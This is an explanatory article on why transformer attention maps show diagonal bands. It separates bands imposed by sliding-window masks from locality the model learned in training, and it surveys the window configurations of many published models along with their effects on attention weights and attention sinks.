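# Diagonal bands in attention maps: sliding-window masks and learned locality in transformers

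## What is an attention map, and why do some show a diagonal band?

An attention map is a picture of how one component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, distributes its attention over a text. The text runs down the side and along the top, and the brightness of each cell shows how strongly the word on the left draws on the word above. Many maps have a bright band along the diagonal, which means that each word draws mostly on the words just before it. In some models, a built-in rule called a sliding-window mask blocks attention to words farther away. In others, the model could attend to every earlier word but learned during training to concentrate on nearby ones. The maps can look alike in both cases, so a diagonal band alone doesn't show whether a mask or training produced it.

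### From tokens to attention weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Attention is the only step in a layer that moves information from one token to another. The model needs this step for sentences such as Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb "are" agrees with "keys", four words back, and not with "cabinet", the word just before it.

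Each attention layer contains several heads, small units that run side by side, each with its own trained parameters. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), had eight heads per layer. From the vector of each token a head computes three shorter vectors. The query represents the token in its role as the one collecting information, the key represents it as a candidate to collect from, and the value holds the content it contributes. The head then compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j*:

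$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This number is the logit, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. "Logit" can also mean a model's output score for a candidate next token, which is a different quantity. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because they suspected that large dot products would make the gradients in the next step extremely small, leaving little signal for training.

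The next step is the softmax, which turns a row of logits into positive weights that sum to one. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a mask $M$, which the next part explains, the full computation of one head is:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_{im} + M_{im})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

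Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and $v_j$ is the value of token *j*. The matrix $A$ is the attention map, with queries as rows and keys as columns. Each head produces its own map for each passage, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps per passage.

The distance *i* − *j* is the lag. Cells with the same lag lie on a line parallel to the main diagonal, so a head that always attends to the preceding token produces a thin line one step below the diagonal. The dot product by itself compares the contents of two vectors and has no term for distance. Positional encoding is any scheme that encodes a token's position in the vectors or the logits, so that a head can treat near and far tokens differently.

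### The causal mask and the window mask

A model that learns to predict the next token must not receive that token as input, so the causal mask sets $M_{ij}$ to zero where *j* ≤ *i* and to minus infinity where *j* > *i*. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens receive a weight of zero, and the upper right half of every causal attention map is empty. A layer with only this mask is called a full-attention layer, because each token may attend to itself and every earlier token.

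A sliding-window mask adds a limit on the other side. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes it as

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 \le i - j < W \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *W*, the window, is the number of positions open to each token, counting the token itself. A layer with this mask is a windowed layer. The formal definition in Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, also allows heads that sit side by side to have different masks, so strictly the mask is a property of the head.

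Designers impose windows mainly to save computation. On a text of 100,000 tokens, the causal mask leaves about five billion query-key pairs for each head, and a window of 1,000 leaves about a hundred million. Vaswani and colleagues already proposed restricting attention to a neighbourhood for very long texts, and noted that information then needs more steps to travel between distant positions. Designers can also use windows to improve quality. In Li and Cotterell's experiments on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, models that combined local and global attention predicted text better than purely global ones. In either case, the designers set the window's width before training.

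For six tokens and *W* = 3 the two masks look like this, with 1 for a permitted key and a dot for a removed one:

```
             causal mask         window mask, W = 3

key          1 2 3 4 5 6         1 2 3 4 5 6

query 1      1 . . . . .         1 . . . . .
query 2      1 1 . . . .         1 1 . . . .
query 3      1 1 1 . . .         1 1 1 . . .
query 4      1 1 1 1 . .         . 1 1 1 . .
query 5      1 1 1 1 1 .         . . 1 1 1 .
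query 6      1 1 1 1 1 1         . . . 1 1 1
```

The first three rows are the same on both sides because token 3 has only two predecessors, and a window of three covers them all. The masks first differ at row 4, where the window no longer includes token 1. From there, the window moves one token to the right with each row. The documentation for Modular's *SlidingWindowCausalMask*, a software component that applies this mask, has the same drawing for seven tokens. In general, the first *W* rows are identical under both masks, so a windowed map begins as a triangle and becomes a band from row *W* + 1.

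If a layer has a window of 4,096 tokens and the text is 1,000 tokens long, the window removes nothing. The layer computes exactly what a full-attention layer with the same parameters would, so any diagonal band in its map comes from something other than the window.

### Whether the window counts the current token

Software packages and papers disagree about what a window "of size 3" is. Three rules are in use, and for token 6 they give different results:

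| Rule for a stated size of 3 | Keys open to token 6 | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| *i* − 3 < *j* ≤ *i* | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |
| *i* − 3 ≤ *j* ≤ *i* | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| *i* − 3 ≤ *j* < *i* | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

Raschka's formula, Modular's drawing and the definition in *GatedFWA* (2025), a paper on a faster form of windowed attention, follow the top row. FlashAttention's *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, a widely used attention library, follows the middle row, with bounds that include both ends. So does ONNX's *Attention*, part of a standard format for exchanging models, where a left window of 2 means the current key and the two before it. Li and Cotterell use the bottom row, which leaves out the current token. They got their best results with a window of one, which in their notation means only the preceding token. Under Raschka's formula, a window of one would let each token attend only to itself.

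Text and code can give different window sizes even within one document. PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, a post introducing a tool for custom masks, describes a window over the 1,024 most recent tokens, but its sample code allows every lag from 0 to 1,024, a total of 1,025 keys.

Leaving out one key in a thousand can noticeably change the output of attention. In the bug report *fused CUDNN attention kernel and sliding window attention*, Marks101 (2024) ran the same random inputs through different implementations of windowed attention. Two of them agreed to within 0.03, while a third was off by as much as 4.9. A developer found that NVIDIA's cuDNN library left out the oldest key in the window and the others kept it. Once the definitions matched, the gap fell to 0.03. The test script had also set the scaling of the logits to 1 instead of the usual 1/8, which makes the weights far more lopsided and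 lets a single key dominate a row, so the effect in a trained model would probably be smaller. But it can still matter. onnxruntime's *Fix Local Attention off by 1 bug* records a similar mismatch in software that runs trained models, where the extra key led to accuracy problems during text generation.

### Where a band can come from

The simplest cause of a diagonal band is the mask. Suppose a head has learned nothing and all its logits are equal. In a full-attention layer, token 6 then gives a sixth of its weight to each of tokens 1 to 6, and no band appears. In a windowed layer with *W* = 3, it gives a third each to tokens 4, 5 and 6, and the map shows a band with a sharp edge. This even spread over all permitted keys is the uniform baseline. A band that exists because the mask sets everything outside it to zero is a mask-imposed band. The mask can also affect the model's behaviour. *Shared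 KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested how far back a model with a window of 4,096 could retrieve information and found the limit between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, so close to *W* that something the model learned is unlikely to explain it.

A band can also appear because a head learns in training to give more weight to tokens at certain lags, whatever those tokens are. Vaswani and colleagues built their positional encoding from sine and cosine waves because they hypothesized that this would make attending by relative position easy to learn. With these waves, the encoding of the later position is a linear function of the encoding of the earlier one for any fixed offset. Translation quality was nearly identical when they replaced the waves with learned position vectors, so the waves are not essential. Rotary encoding, a later scheme, makes the logits depend on the lag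 more directly.

Some designs fall between a mask and a learned preference. ALiBi, one of the variants in the PyTorch post, subtracts from each logit a penalty proportional to the lag. The designer usually fixes the rate for each head before training. The penalty doesn't block any key, but it puts distant keys at a disadvantage that isn't learned.

The remaining cause is the text itself. A head may match on content regardless of distance and still produce a band because the matching words are nearby. Many grammatical relations join neighbouring words, so a head that links verbs to their subjects will often attend one or two tokens back. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026), a paper on windowed attention in another type of network, separates content from position with the sentences "Yesterday Alice thanked Bob" and "Alice warmly thanked Bob". Counting back from "Bob", "Alice" is at lag 2 in the first sentence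 and lag 3 in the second. A head that always attends at lag 2 therefore attends to "warmly" in the second sentence, while a head that matches the person who acted still attends to "Alice". On a text made up only of sentences like the first, the two heads would have the same map.

Learned locality is a concentration of attention on nearby tokens that the mask did not require, whether it comes from a preference for nearby positions or from a match on content. It appears to be common. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes attention as largely local and says that very early tokens get negligible weight from later ones, except for attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive much attention whatever their content. The paper does not separate positional preference from content matching. Because old tokens get so little weight,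 its method masks them in the deeper layers, using a window that narrows from layer to layer. An attention map taken after this masking has an edge created by the method, although the model had already learned the locality that justified it.

A mask and learned locality can also shape the same map. Song trained small models with attention windows of only four tokens. An even spread would put a quarter of the weight on each position, but the largest weight fell on the current token or the one before it in at least 94 percent of windows. The mask prevents any weight beyond lag 3, while the concentration at lags 0 and 1 comes from training. These heads mix neighbouring tokens before a recurrent step, so the figures do not carry over to ordinary attention layers.

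### What goes wrong when the causes are confused

Jurafsky and Martin discuss the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", in which "it" could refer to the chicken or the road. Suppose one head's attention map has a bright cell where the row for "it" meets the column for "road", and nothing at "chicken". In a full-attention layer, this shows that the head favoured "road", since it could have attended to either noun. Now suppose the layer has a window of three tokens and each word is one token. "Road" is at lag 2 and "chicken" at lag 6, so "chicken" gets zero weight however high its logit. The same map then contains no information about which noun the head would have favoured without the window, and it would be a mistake to read it as a learned preference.

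Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a learned band for a limit of the architecture. A full-attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the last hundred tokens of one text still includes the older keys in its softmax, and on another text one of them may have the highest logit in the row. Raschka warns that deleting the older tokens from memory changes the output of a model trained for full attention.

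Mistaking a property of the text for a property of the head is harder to notice, because you can't check for it in the code. A head that links verbs to their subjects looks like a previous-token head if every subject in the text comes directly before its verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the bright cell for "are" moves to lag 4, because its subject, "keys", is four words earlier.

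## Which models impose a window, and what do their maps look like?

Developers of open models usually publish the window size and the order of windowed and full-attention layers, so readers can check whether a mask could have produced a given band. The answer often differs between layers. Some early designs also had masks with blocks, stripes, and full rows and columns. Later designs mostly use a plain band in some layers and the full causal triangle in others.

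### The Sparse Transformer's stripes and blocks

One early set of masks imitated patterns that a network had learned without them. Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, trained a 128-layer network with full attention on small images and inspected its attention maps. Many early layers attended mostly to neighbouring positions. Layers 19 and 20 attended separately along the rows and columns of the image, and several other layers had global patterns that changed with the input. Since most of the maps gave little weight to most positions, Child and colleagues expected that they could restrict attention in advance with little loss in performance. They tested two restricted patterns and called the resulting models Sparse Transformers.

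Their strided pattern depends on a number *l*, the stride, which they set close to the square root of the text length. One head attends to every lag from 0 to *l*, which draws a band. Another attends only where

$$(i - j) \bmod l = 0,$$

that is, at lags 0, *l*, 2*l* and so on. Its map consists of thin lines parallel to the diagonal. Anyone who didn't know about the mask could easily take those lines for a learned preference for certain distances.

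The alternative, which they called the fixed pattern, cuts the text into blocks of *l* tokens. A token may attend to another only if both are in the same block:

$$\lfloor j/l \rfloor = \lfloor i/l \rfloor$$

The brackets round down to a whole number. Another head connects the blocks by letting each token attend to the last few positions of every earlier block, which adds vertical stripes to the map.

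Attention within blocks now usually goes by the name chunked attention. The textbook-style overview *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) treats "local attention" and "chunked attention" as the same thing, so a paper that describes a layer as local may mean blocks and not a sliding window. With six tokens and a size of three, the two masks compare as follows:

```
             window mask, W = 3      chunk mask, size 3

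key          1 2 3 4 5 6             1 2 3 4 5 6

query 1      1 . . . . .             1 . . . . .
query 2      1 1 . . . .             1 1 . . . .
query 3      1 1 1 . . .             1 1 1 . . .
query 4      . 1 1 1 . .             . . . 1 . .
query 5      . . 1 1 1 .             . . . 1 1 .
query 6      . . . 1 1 1             . . . 1 1 1
```

In a chunked layer, how far back a token can attend depends on its position in the chunk. Token 4 starts a new chunk, so it can attend only to itself and not to token 3, while token 6 can attend two places back. The map therefore shows a row of separate triangles along the diagonal, or squares if the model also attends to later tokens. The left edge of each block is vertical, whereas the edge of a sliding window runs parallel to the diagonal.

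On a collection of Wikipedia text, the fixed pattern reached 0.99 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 1.00 for full attention and 1.13 for the strided pattern. On images, the strided pattern did best, scoring 2.80 against 2.82 for full attention and 2.85 for the fixed pattern. Child and colleagues explain that the rows of an image repeat at a regular distance but text has no such period, so on text the strided pattern can fail to carry information to where the model needs it. Because that explanation concerns the lines at multiples of *l*, the poor result on text is weak evidence against the band itself.

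### Longformer

In *Longformer*, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) built two kinds of model for long documents around a sliding window and added three features that change the map. One model predicts text character by character and attends only backwards. The other handles tasks such as question answering, where the whole text is available from the start, so each token can also attend to later ones. Its 512-token window covers 256 tokens on each side, so the band lies on both sides of the diagonal.

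In the character model, the window widens with depth. At the start of training it covered 32 characters in the bottom layer and 512 in the top layer. Training had five phases, and the window doubled at each new phase, reaching 512 characters in the bottom layer and 8,192 in the top. The window started small because the model needed many updates to learn local context before it could use longer context. Maps from such a model show a narrow band in the bottom layer and a broad one in the top layer. Beltagy and colleagues chose these widths before training, so the broader band is not evidence that the higher layers learned to attend farther back.

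They also tested whether the order of the widths matters. Their measure was again prediction error in bits, this time per character:

| Windows from bottom to top layer | Error |
|---|---|
| Narrowing, 512 to 32 | 1.24 |
| Constant, 230 | 1.23 |
| Widening, 32 to 512 | 1.21 |

The differences are small, and Beltagy and colleagues stopped these runs early to save computing time. They caution that the ranking could change with full training.

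The second feature is dilation, which leaves gaps in the window. With a gap of one position, a head attends at lags 0, 2, 4 and so on, and its map shows a striped band. The same number of keys then covers about twice the distance. In the 12-layer character model, the lower six layers have no gaps. In each of the upper six, two of the eight heads have gaps, which grow from one position to three in the top two layers, and the other six heads keep a solid band. Dilation lowered this model's error from 1.21 to 1.20. It hurt performance when Beltagy and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, which had already been trained with full attention. They suspect that the pretrained weights were incompatible with the gaps.

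Finally, Longformer gives a few chosen tokens global attention. Each of these tokens attends to the whole text, which fills its row of the map, and every other token attends to it, which fills its column. The map therefore shows a diagonal band crossed by a few horizontal and vertical lines. For question answering, the chosen tokens are those of the question. For classification, Longformer uses a special token that summarizes the text. A bright column can also be an attention sink, but here the mask allows the full column and the task determines its position. Global attention mattered far more than the details of the window. On WikiHop, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 73.8 to 72.2 percent without separate query, key and value parameters for the global tokens, and to 65.5 percent when global attention was removed as well.

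*Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies sliding windows, dilated positions and global tokens as fixed-pattern masks because none of them depends on the content of the text. Other sparse methods score blocks of text and keep only the most relevant ones, or group keys by similarity. The empty regions in those maps move from one text to the next and can't be predicted from a configuration file.

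### Alternating layers in GPT-3 and GPT-Neo

OpenAI's GPT-3 adopted the band from the Sparse Transformer in only some of its layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, describes dense layers alternating with "locally banded" ones. The largest version has 96 layers, so 48 would show a band and 48 the full triangle. The description of the architecture doesn't give the band's width, but it must be less than the 2,048-token context to have any effect.

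A model that mixes windowed and full-attention layers in this way is a window hybrid. GPT-Neo, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, alternates the two layer types in the same way, with a window of 256 tokens.

### Mistral 7B, with and without its window

In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) gave all 32 of the model's layers a window of 4,096 tokens and listed a context length of 8,192. They argue that information can still come from farther back by passing through several layers. Like the PyTorch post, their paper defines the window inconsistently, as *W* keys in a caption and *W* + 1 in the main text.

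The window mainly saves memory. During text generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. In Mistral 7B the cache has *W* slots, and token *i* goes into slot *i* mod *W*, where it overwrites the token that has just left the window. At 32,000 tokens this cuts the cache to an eighth of its full size.

At the full context of 8,192 tokens, the window removes only a quarter of the query-key pairs that the causal mask allows, so the map looks like a large triangle without its lower left corner rather than a narrow band.

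According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Mistral AI removed the window in version 0.2 and raised the context length to 32,000 tokens. A diagonal band in a map of version 0.2 must therefore have another cause, even on a very long text. Version 0.2 was also trained for the longer context, so it differs from version 0.1 in more than its mask. In the same paper's experiments, version 0.1 with its window switched off could retrieve a hidden number anywhere in texts of 8,000 tokens, but at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens it failed every time and produced repetitive nonsense.

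### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Google's open Gemma models returned to the mixed design. In *Gemma 2* (2024), every other layer has a window of 4,096 tokens, and the rest cover the full context of 8,192. As in Mistral 7B, the windowed maps lose only a corner, and only when the text is longer than the window.

Gemma 3 has narrower windows and more of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes windows of 1,024 tokens and a repeating pattern of five windowed layers followed by one full-attention layer, starting with a windowed one. According to *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the four-billion-parameter version has 34 layers of eight heads. Layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 therefore use full attention, and the last four layers are windowed. Of the 272 maps per passage, 232 come from windowed layers, or about 85 percent.

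Google DeepMind tested how windowing affects quality by measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. It varied the number of windowed layers per full-attention layer from one, as in Gemma 2, to seven, and found a "minimal" effect even at seven. In models with two billion parameters and either one or three windowed layers per full-attention layer, it could also shrink the window considerably without affecting perplexity. Windowing also saves a lot of memory. On a text of 32,000 tokens, the cache of a model with only full-attention layers added 60 percent to the memory used by the model itself. With three windowed layers per full-attention layer and windows of 1,024 tokens, the cache added less than 15 percent.

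These tests support the claim that most layers don't need distant tokens as long as a few layers can still attend to them. They are less informative about tasks that depend on distant text. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a test text, so worse predictions for the few tokens that depend on a passage many pages back would hardly change it.

The two kinds of layers in Gemma 3 also encode position differently. Rotary encoding turns pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the dot product depends on the difference between the angles and hence on the lag. Some pairs turn faster than others, and a setting called the base determines how slow the slowest ones are. Google DeepMind kept the base at 10,000 in the windowed layers, so the slowest pair completes a turn in roughly 60,000 tokens, which is ample for lags below 1,024. The full-attention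 layers must cover 128,000 tokens in all but the smallest version. With a base of 10,000, even the slowest pair would turn twice over that length and give some distant lags the same angle. These layers use a base of one million instead, so the slowest pair takes more than five million tokens to complete a turn.

In Gemma 3, differences between the attention maps of windowed and full-attention layers can come from the rotary base as well as from the mask. If someone copied a head's parameters from a windowed layer into a full-attention layer, its logits would change even for tokens inside the window.

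*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model meant to run on personal devices. Its 52 layers repeat a pattern of three windowed layers and one full-attention layer, with a window of 2,048 tokens. Only the windowed layers have rotary encoding. The full-attention layers have no position encoding and rely on the position information that the windowed layers have already added to the token vectors.

### Windows of 128 tokens

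In the newer models with the narrowest windows, a page of ordinary text is long enough to show the band. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that, like GPT-3, alternate windowed and full-attention layers. Their window is 128 tokens. The larger model has 18 windowed layers out of 36, the smaller has 12 out of 24, and every layer has 64 heads. Both models also have a learned term in the softmax that lets a head give little weight to every token.

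ZGCM-1 (Zhongguancun Academy, 2026), a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics and web search, combines the 128-token window with Gemma 3's ratio. Of its 32 layers, 27 are windowed, and layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 again use full attention. At 256,000 tokens, the windows reduce the cache from 32 to 5 gigabytes.

To choose the ratio, Zhongguancun Academy trained several versions on ten billion tokens each and compared their prediction error over the last 50 training steps:

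| Windowed layers per full-attention layer | Error |
|---|---|
| None (full attention throughout) | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 1.93 |

The version with five windowed layers was also the fastest, and its speed relative to full attention rose with the length of the text, from 1.13 times as fast at 4,000 tokens to 3.94 times at 256,000. The agreement with Gemma 3's tests is some evidence that the ratio does little harm. It is weaker evidence about the width of the window, because Zhongguancun Academy lists the 128-token window among the features added for the final model. The training texts in the comparison were also only 4,096 tokens long.

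The windowed layers of ZGCM-1 have a further component that an attention map leaves out. After a head has formed its weighted sum of values, the layer multiplies each number in the result by a learned gate between zero and one:

$$\text{output} = \text{band attention} \odot \sigma(\text{gate})$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is the function that keeps the gate between zero and one. If the gate is near zero, a head contributes almost nothing to the model's computation, even if its map has a bright band.

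Other developers use three windowed layers per full-attention layer. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists two such models, OLMo 3 and the multilingual Tiny Aya. The ratio alone isn't enough to predict the maps, as another model on the list shows. OLMo-Hybrid, a sister model of OLMo 3, also has a three-to-one ratio, but three quarters of its layers are recurrent. These layers compress the past into a fixed-size state and have no keys to attend to one by one, so they have no softmax attention maps. Any band in the maps of the remaining quarter is not caused by a window.

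Window sizes show no clear trend towards a single value. Between 2023 and 2025, windows shrank from 4,096 to 128 tokens, but Muse Glimmer 30B, released in October 2026, has a window of 2,048. Tan, Shen and colleagues reviewed 59 documented model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) and found that developers increasingly mix different kinds of layers and that designs have become more varied.

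### Windowed and full heads in the same layer

Designers can also mix masks within a layer. Child and colleagues described three ways to combine their patterns: alternate them from layer to layer, merge them into one head, or assign them to different heads. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) presents the Sparse Transformer as having half its heads local and half strided, which is the third method. But Child and colleagues merged the patterns in their Wikipedia experiments, so every head had the same mask.

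When heads in one layer have different masks, a reader can't tell from the layer number whether a map is windowed. The common practice of averaging a layer's heads can then be misleading. In a layer with two heads at the uniform baseline, one with full attention and one with a window of three, token 6's average weight is 1/4 on each of the last three tokens and 1/12 on each of the others. In that row of the averaged map, the band is three times as bright as the rest, which looks just like the map of a full-attention head that puts more weight on nearby tokens. Averaging over all the layers of a window hybrid has the same effect.

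Mixing different kinds of heads within a layer doesn't always work well. *RATTENTION* (2025) tested three-billion-parameter models that, like the earlier model Hymba, combined windowed heads with heads using linear attention, a recurrent method that replaces the separate keys with a running summary. These models performed worse than the paper's main design. The suggested reason is that both kinds of heads strongly favour recent tokens and so largely duplicate each other. The result doesn't rule out mixing windowed heads with full-attention heads, which can attend to tokens outside the window.

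### How long a text must be before the window shows

For a text of *n* tokens, where *n* is larger than *W*, the number of query-key pairs inside the window is

$$\frac{W(W+1)}{2} + (n - W)\,W.$$

Dividing by the *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs that the causal mask allows gives the share of the triangle that remains open:

| Text length | *W* = 128 | *W* = 1,024 | *W* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 24% | 100% | 100% |
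| 10,000 tokens | 2.5% | 19% | 65% |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.26% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

On a text of 1,000 tokens, the windowed layers of gpt-oss show a clear band, while the window has no effect in Gemma 3 or Mistral 7B. If the text is 100,000 tokens long and the map is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 100 tokens, so a 128-token window appears as a line about one pixel wide. This line looks the same as the one produced by a head that attends only to the preceding token.

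### Windows and layers by model

Layers count from 1, and the ratio gives windowed layers to full-attention layers.

| Model | Window in tokens | Ratio | Windowed layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer for text (2019) | blocks of 128, plus stripes | no full layers | all 30, with a chunk mask |
| Longformer, 12-layer character model (2020) | 32 to 512 at first, 512 to 8,192 at the end | no full layers | all 12 |
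| GPT-3, largest version (2020) | not stated | 1:1 | 48 of 96, alternating |
| GPT-Neo (2021) | 256 | 1:1 | every other layer |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (2023) | 4,096 | no full layers | all 32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | none | no windowed layers | none |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 4,096 | 1:1 | every other layer |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 1,024 | 5:1 | all 34 except 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 128 | 1:1 | 18 of 36, alternating |
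| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 128 | 1:1 | 12 of 24, alternating |
| OLMo 3 | – | 3:1 | three of every four |
| Tiny Aya | – | 3:1 | three of every four |
| ZGCM-1 (2026) | 128 | 5:1, plus two windowed layers | all 32 except 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (2026) | 2,048 | 3:1 | all 52 except 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 52 |

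## What does a window do to the weights inside the band?

A window sets the weights outside the band to zero and raises the ones inside it. The softmax makes every row of a map sum to one, so when the mask removes the distant keys, their weight goes to the keys that remain. A windowed map is therefore brighter near the diagonal than a full-attention map with the same logits, and measures of how far back a head attends are lower.

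### The same logits with and without a window

Write $A_{ij}$ for the weights of token *i* under the causal mask and $A^{W}_{ij}$ for its weights under a window of *W* tokens:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad A^{W}_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i-W < m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The numerators are identical, but the second sum covers only the last *W* tokens. Let $p_i$ be the share of the full-attention weight that already lay inside the window. It equals the shorter sum divided by the longer one, so

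$$A^{W}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{p_i}, \qquad p_i = \sum_{i-W < m \le i} A_{im}.$$

This rescaling is called renormalisation. It multiplies every weight inside the window by the same factor, $1/p_i$.

Here is an invented row for token 6, before and after a window of three tokens:

| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
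| *W* = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three nearest keys held 0.60 of the weight, so each key's weight grows by a factor of 1/0.60, or 1.67. The mean lag, the average distance weighted by attention, falls from 2.25 to 0.67. Most of the drop comes from the key at lag 5, which contributed 1.5 to the original mean. No logit changed, so the lower mean lag doesn't show that the second head learned to attend more locally.

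A window does not change the ratios between the remaining weights. The current token has 1.5 times the weight of the previous token in both rows, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. A windowed map therefore reliably shows how a head ranks the keys inside the window.

The window raises the remaining weights by a factor that can differ greatly from row to row. If 95 percent of a token's weight lay inside the window before masking, the remaining weights rise by about 5 percent. If 10 percent lay inside, they rise tenfold.

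The formula holds for one layer whose input stays the same. If the layers below also have windows, they pass on different token vectors, and the logits change as well.

### Ceilings on entropy and mean lag

Researchers often summarize a map with a few numbers, and a window limits the values these can take. Entropy measures how evenly a row spreads its weight:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$$

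The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one key has all the weight and highest when all permitted keys have equal weight. With *W* keys, the maximum is ln *W*. The mean lag is (*W* − 1)/2 when the weights are equal and reaches its maximum of *W* − 1 only when all the weight is on the oldest key in the window.

| Keys open to the token | Highest entropy | Mean lag at the uniform baseline | Highest mean lag |
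|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (windowed layer of gpt-oss) | 4.85 | 63.5 | 127 |
| 1,024 (windowed layer of Gemma 3) | 6.93 | 511.5 | 1,023 |
| 100,000 (full attention, token 100,000) | 11.51 | 49,999.5 | 99,999 |

A windowed head in gpt-oss with a mean lag of 60 looks about as far back on average as it would if it split its weight evenly across the window, but a full-attention head with the same mean lag at token 100,000 is extremely local.

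A window can lower the entropy of a row's weights while raising it as a share of the maximum possible entropy. In the invented row, the window lowers entropy from 1.57 to 1.01, which suggests more concentrated attention. But the maximum also falls, from ln 6 to ln 3, and entropy rises from 88 to 92 percent of the maximum, which suggests less concentrated attention.

Averages over a whole model have the same problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) defines attention entropy as an average over all heads in all softmax layers. In a hybrid of windowed and full-attention layers, this average would mix heads with very different maximum entropies, so a designer could lower it just by converting some full-attention layers to windowed ones.

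### Attention sinks and the first token

Renormalisation has its largest effect on heads with an attention sink. The softmax weights in each row sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, and in most trained transformers much of the surplus goes to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues, who measured a model with 15 billion parameters and found that the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average and 83 percent in one layer.

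Researchers noticed how much models depend on this token when they tried to do without it. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* recounts the work behind StreamingLLM, a method for running language models on very long texts. The work began in 2023 with a student internship at Meta. When the cache kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens to save memory, the model's perplexity shot up and it produced nonsense as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Those tokens often carried little information, and sometimes included just a marker for the start of the text. Attention maps of Llama 2 then showed that most layers attended heavily to them, whatever the current token was.

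MIT HAN Lab attributes the collapse to the softmax denominator, which becomes much smaller when the sink disappears. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to the first token and 0.10 to the tokens in the window. Once the first token leaves, $p_i$ is 0.10 and every remaining weight grows tenfold. Sink tokens tend to have value vectors close to zero, so the head had been adding very little to the model's computation. It now adds about ten times as much, and later layers never received such input in training.

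StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and applies the sliding window to the rest. Its maps have a diagonal band and a separate stripe, four tokens wide, along the left edge. With this change, perplexity stayed stable over four million tokens.

To find out why models need four initial tokens in the cache rather than one, the StreamingLLM team trained two models with 160 million parameters each, one normally and one with a special sink token at the start of every training text. The first model needed four initial tokens to remain stable, but the second needed only its sink token.

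On a long text, the sink can also show up in a windowed map as a bright column at the left edge, which stops at row *W* + 1, where the first token leaves the window. From that row on, that weight has to go to other tokens, and what happens then depends on whether the model was trained with the window.

### Why a trained windowed head differs from a truncated one

If a window is applied to a trained full-attention head, renormalising the weights inside the band gives the new map. This does not predict the map of a head trained with the window from the start, because the mask also affects which logits the head learns.

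During training, a masked key has a weight of exactly zero, and a small change to its logit doesn't affect the output, so the logit receives no gradient. Training therefore doesn't teach the head to give distant keys sensible logits, or penalize a high logit for a useless key 10,000 tokens back. For the keys inside the window, the head learns logits that work when those keys share all the weight. If no nearby token is useful, the head must learn to handle the unneeded weight without placing it on a distant first token.

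Removing the mask from a trained windowed head therefore does not reveal learned preferences that the mask was hiding, because many of the logits it exposes never affected training. Those logits are not necessarily harmful, though, since Mistral 7B v0.1 still passed the retrieval test at 8,000 tokens with its window switched off.

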